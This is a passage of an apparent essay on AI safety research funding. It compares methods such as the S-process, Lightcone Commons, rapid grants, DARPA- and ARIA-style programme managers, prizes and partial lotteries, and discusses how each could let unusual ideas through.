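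It would not be enough to measure how often this happens. Suppose 10% of funded projects produce an important result, compared with 5% of refused projects, whoever does the work. Researchers would need about 430 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Coefficient made 232 safety grants in 2025, so the largest funders could probably collect enough cases within two or three years if they worked together.

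Even a complete record of refusals would miss ideas that nobody submitted. Funders could look for these by paying an independent group to ask safety researchers each year, in confidence, what they would work on if they had a guaranteed salary and no need to please anyone. The group could compare the answers with what the same people proposed. If many wanted to work on agent foundations but applied for money to run evaluations, the gap would be the first direct measurement of how much funders steer the field.

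## Ways of giving money meant to let more ideas through

Funders can change how they choose projects without a complete record of past refusals. Several have tried new methods, many of which let one enthusiastic person get a project funded. These methods mainly aim to keep promising ideas from being filtered out, though some also deliver money faster.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, also for Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka developed its method, the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

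The funders first choose recommenders to judge the applications. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much money the project already has. The curve falls because the first dollars might pay for a crucial experiment and the last ones for better office space. The recommenders compare and debate their curves, then revise them. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, and these determine how much money each recommender directs. A computer program then cycles through the recommenders, each time putting a small sum into the project that the recommender's curves rate highest at that point. The funders make the final decisions.

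Suppose Maya and Tom are recommenders with $60,000 each, and every turn is worth $20,000. They rate three projects as follows:

| Project | Maya's value for the first, second and third $20,000 | Tom's value for the same amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Training course | 7, 5, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Theory | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

On their first turns, Maya funds evaluations (10) and Tom funds theory (9). They make the same choices on their second turns (8 for Maya, 7 for Tom). On the third turn, Maya prefers the course (7) to more evaluations (6), while Tom still prefers theory (5). Theory ends up with $60,000, evaluations with $40,000 and the course with $20,000.

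Theory gets the most money even though Maya thinks it's worthless. If both recommenders had to approve every grant, it would get nothing. If the program used the average of their ratings, it would get $20,000. It would also get $20,000 if the funder trusted Tom less and let him direct only $20,000, with Maya directing the other $100,000.

Something similar happens in real rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much each of three panels, called tracks, contributed to each grant. About a third of the grants had money from only one track. The three-person Freedom Track supplied $161,000 of the $244,000 recommended for the Agent Foundations Field Network, so the method has helped at least one subject that many safety funders pass over.

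The fund also uses a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, which favours projects that many people like. It accounted for about a tenth of the money in 2025 and a sixth in 2026.

### Trouble in the 2026 round

In 2026 the fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, up from $34.33 million the year before. About half of the 2026 money, $31.22 million, came through the Freedom Track, which the fund had expected to direct only $2–4 million, according to Manifund. A minority view can therefore receive a lot of money in the S-process, but only if the funders trust the people who hold it.

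The recommenders struggled with the number of applications, which rose from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. One of them complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that they had an hour to rate their interest in 150 to 200 proposals, or about 20 seconds for each. The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, agreed with the specific criticisms but was positive about the process overall. He had taken part four times and always spent more than the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times more.

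The method also depends on recommenders drawing curves that match their opinions. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, one experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed some curves after a colleague objected. Subtler mistakes would be hard to notice, and could easily leave a large project with less money than its supporters meant it to have.

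A worse problem arose when Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, declined to arrange some of the grants recommenders wanted. The company accepts responsibility for the effects of grants it arranges, and objects if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. At first it told recommenders that its panel of nine outside organisations could veto grants, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says this was a mistake and that the panel only gives advice.

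Under the S-process, a project can get through if one recommender likes it enough, but the company's review meant that some projects needed another approval. Extra review makes sense for the few projects that might seriously harm outsiders. But the panel considered roughly one proposal in six, and at least three of its members, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, had been recommended for grants in 2025. They know the field well, but they may also compete with the applicants for money and staff.

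The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants in detail but says that in general it "does not track grantee activity after a grant" (2026). Nobody has measured whether projects with one enthusiastic supporter do better or worse than projects that everyone liked. The fund has published a list of what it would have supported in 2025 with another $5 million, so researchers could follow a group that narrowly missed funding.

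### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched a rival version of the S-process in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains that funders can join or leave at any time and see the applications before they commit any money. They can follow evaluators they trust, bring their own, or choose projects themselves.

When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million wants a project to get $100,000, and a funder with $1 million wants it to get $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each contributes $75,000.

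Applicants to Lightcone Commons answer only four main questions, and evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know. Funders and evaluators can criticise one another's choices but can't block them. The lack of a veto protects unpopular ideas better than the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in 2026. It also makes harmful projects easier to fund, because a funder can ignore every objection. Lightcone Commons can refuse to handle a particular payment, but the funder can send the money directly.

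Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. If all of the $45 million expected in the first round went through them at the full rate, the fifteen evaluators would share $900,000, averaging $60,000 each. The fee pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what rich people already like. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* raises a version of this worry. Habryka answers that evaluators with different views criticise one another, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation to protect and tend not to disagree in public. Open criticism should help catch bad arguments, but it may not help an evaluator whose preferences no funder shares.

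Lightcone Commons had not published the results of its first round by 1 November 2026, though the forecasting site Manifold Markets had announced a $275,000 grant from it. So outsiders can assess only the round's rules and expected size for now. Habryka hopes to run rounds every month and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

### Regranting and fast small grants

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round wait about five months for a decision. To get money out sooner, the fund gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Each Speculator can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the application.

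The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) adjusts a Speculator's budget according to how highly the next round's recommenders value the grant. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives the example of Alice, a Speculator who has $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it. If the recommenders think well of the project, the fund adds $99,000, which gives her $249,000 to grant. If they think it worthless, she is left with $150,000.

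These rules reward Speculators who find good projects early, but also those who predict what the recommenders will like. A Speculator with unusual tastes may therefore lose influence even if their projects later succeed, because the fund sets budgets based on the recommenders' opinions rather than how the projects turn out.

Speculation Grants have also become a way into the main round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders can add applications that haven't, but an applicant who fails to interest any Speculator is at a serious disadvantage. Forty Speculators should notice more unusual ideas than one screening panel, provided their tastes differ.

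Manifund's own website works more openly. Applicants post proposals in public, and ordinary donors or regrantors with budgets can fund them, sometimes within days. About 167 projects received $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026, an average of around $42,000 each. Anyone can see a proposal that one regrantor has ignored and fund it. But some people won't want to publish an idea that a competitor could copy or that might be dangerous.

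BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes some of the smallest and fastest grants. It had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, not counting those for starting new organisations. Later that month, BlueDot's *Grants* listed 1,473, including 19 for new organisations. Most were Rapid Grants, for which applicants fill in a 15-minute form and wait about five days. The maximum Rapid Grant is $20,000, but the average was about $3,200. The 84 grants for people changing careers cost more in total than all 1,359 Rapid Grants.

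A few hundred dollars can be enough to find out whether a safety experiment is worth repeating on a larger model. BlueDot's first 77 rapid grants mostly paid for compute and access to AI models, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot judged the programme a success and expanded it, but did not compare the people it funded with those it refused. It asks grantees for a short report when they finish, so it could publish better evidence.

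BlueDot's grants are fast and open, but BlueDot is more likely to fund people who have taken its courses or already belong to the field, according to its *Rapid Grants*. Much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, so BlueDot gives applicants another funder to judge their ideas but doesn't make the field much less dependent on one fortune.

Lightcone Commons imported recent applications to grantmaking.ai, which at very little cost gave another chance to many applicants grantmaking.ai couldn't afford to fund. If more funders shared applications like this, researchers could reach several judges with one form.

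Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, the best-known fast funding programme outside AI safety, in April 2020 to pay for research on Covid-19. They aimed to decide on applications within 48 hours. In a later survey of recipients, 64% said their project would not have happened without the grant. This is some evidence about the programme's results, but recipients may have exaggerated out of gratitude, and the survey could not show what happened to refused projects.

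In the same survey, about 78% of scientists said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing grants however they liked. This is among the most direct evidence that funders steer research, although it comes from biomedical scientists describing what they think they would do.

### Programme managers with wide discretion

All of these programmes mostly fund people who apply. A programme manager can instead decide that a technology should exist and look for people to build it. A reader commenting on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that this would be difficult for a recommender who serves for a few months and then returns to another job.

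DARPA, the American defence research agency, has about 100 programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years. A manager proposes a programme to the agency's leaders and must explain what it would achieve, what is new about the approach and how tests would show progress. If the leaders agree, the manager chooses several teams, visits them and can stop funding those that fall behind. Experts advise on the teams' proposals, but the manager doesn't have to fund the ones with the best average score.

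One open-minded manager can therefore fund an idea that most reviewers dislike. DARPA backed Moderna's mRNA work in 2013, when few people thought it would lead to a vaccine. But if the agency dominates a field, as ARPA did in Rosenblatt's time, a manager can also deprive an idea of funding.

Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, a similar agency for energy technology. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its managers tended to choose proposals that divided reviewers, particularly when at least one reviewer rated them very highly. A panel that averaged the scores would have rejected many of those proposals.

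Another study found that start-ups funded by ARPA-E filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, but had no clear advantage in raising money or being bought. The agency didn't choose its companies at random, so some of the difference in patents may come from good selection.

Britain set up its own version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), in 2023 with £800 million. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions before they took effect. If an AI system ran part of an electricity grid, for example, the gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of the grid to prove that each action kept the risk of a blackout below an agreed limit, and would block any action without such a proof.

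The proof would be only as reliable as the model of the grid, and many researchers doubt that more complicated situations could be modelled well enough. A conventional panel might have refused the programme for that reason. ARIA could take the risk because it wanted Dalrymple to pursue an ambitious idea rather than one most experts already accepted. It is too soon to know whether the idea will work or whether ARIA chooses better than a panel would.

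DARPA and ARIA also fund AI safety in other ways. DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers American universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a call for research on how groups of AI systems behave, worth up to $10 million. Companies had published little on that subject, so the call may help fill a gap.

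### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is meant for useful projects that are too big for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a start-up. It hires a full-time team of scientists and engineers to build one tool or dataset for everyone to use, typically with tens of millions of dollars over about five years. When the team finishes, the organisation can close, start a company or hand the work to somebody who will maintain it.

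*Early stage science funding* (Asparouhova, 2023) describes such organisations as part of a new "seed stage" market for science, along with fast grants and scouts who look for promising researchers. The report relies partly on interviews with funders and grantees, which help explain how the programmes work but can't show how much extra science they produce.

The Lean Focused Research Organization, founded in 2023, develops Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI used for many of its 2026 mathematical results. Mathematicians and companies had good reason to want better software, but no single user would gain enough to justify paying for all of it. But Lean began at Microsoft in 2013, and we don't know how far it would have come without the new organisation.

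This way of funding research could suit AI safety researchers who need a shared set of deliberately misaligned models or a large study of chatbot users. It would be a poor choice for a theorist with a half-formed idea, because funders must commit a lot of money to a clear goal at the start. If the goal turns out wrong, a team with a five-year plan may find it awkward to change direction.

### Prizes

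With a prize, the funder names a goal and doesn't have to guess who will reach it. An unknown inventor can win without references, but has to pay for the work first. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people to the edge of space twice in two weeks. The team that won in 2004 had spent more than $20 million, most of it from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

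Suppose a safety experiment costs $300,000 and has a one in five chance of winning a $2 million prize. On average it would bring in $400,000, so a rich laboratory should try it. A graduate student with the same idea and chance of winning can't, unless an investor or a smaller grant covers the cost.

There is some evidence that prizes produce results. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of competitions held by England's Royal Agricultural Society. They found that prizes attracted more inventors and led to more patents, and that medals mattered more than money. But a medal from a respected society could help sell a machine, and that incentive would be missing for a safety result that nobody needs to buy.

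The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies to address security risks before a new model is released. The companies can easily afford to enter. The fund will also consider grants for preparing such inspections, and these grants could help people with less money take part.

The Corrigibility Research Fund awards prizes for finished work, and had awarded $75,000 by the end of September 2026. A finished result is easier to judge than a plan, and winners can spend the money on their next idea. But researchers who abandoned a project because they needed income can't enter it.

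### The UK Alignment Project

Funders can also pool their money and run one competition. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with the Alignment Project, which awarded £27 million to 60 projects in early 2026, an average of £450,000 each. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total.

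The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winners were in eight. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The institute seems to have attracted people well beyond the usual safety groups. A mathematician can apply without founding an organisation, which Coefficient's Project Tailwind would require.

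Pooling saves applicants from writing a separate proposal for every backer, but it also means each idea gets only one decision. If the backers had run separate competitions, an idea that one rejected might have won funding from another. Pooling is a reasonable trade if the selectors are good and come from different fields, though readers can't tell from the list of winning disciplines which good proposals the selectors missed.

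The available figures describe applications and awards, not results, since most of the research has barely begun.

### Partial lotteries

The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and rejected 41 of them. If its selectors could not confidently rank the last few dozen, they could have drawn lots. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones outright, and then draw lots among the rest. As Fang and colleagues argued in the case of the NIH, this makes sense when small differences in score barely predict which project will do better.

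Applying repeatedly also raises the chance of funding in a lottery, whereas a panel with fixed tastes may refuse an idea it dislikes every time. If a good proposal has a 30% chance in each draw, an applicant who enters it four times has a 76% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.7⁴).

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. Reviewers check that each proposal is workable and could transform its field, and the council then draws the winners at random from those that pass. In a survey of applicants, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how they prepared their proposals, so it probably saved them little time.

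Other funders have used lotteries more cautiously. From 2017 to 2020, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation let a jury choose some risky projects and drew others by lot from those the jury judged good enough. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when reviewers can't choose between proposals at the funding cutoff. The British Academy began using a lottery for its small research grants in 2022 and has since reported awards to a more diverse group of researchers and institutions, though this doesn't show whether the research is better.

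A lottery can't help an idea that reviewers reject before the draw. If reviewers mark down the most novel proposals, as Boudreau and colleagues found, many of those proposals will never enter the draw. A funder that wants unusual ideas could enter any proposal that one reviewer strongly supports, unless another reviewer finds a serious danger or a basic error.

Random selection would also let funders measure the effect of their grants. The winners and losers of a draw differ only by chance, so a later difference between the groups would be good evidence of the grants' effect. Suppose the Alignment Project had funded its best 30 proposals outright and drawn another 30 from the remaining 71. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of projects with important results would take roughly 430 randomly funded projects, or about 14 such rounds. The NIH receives tens of thousands of applications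 a year and could randomly fund that many from a single year's proposals near the funding line.
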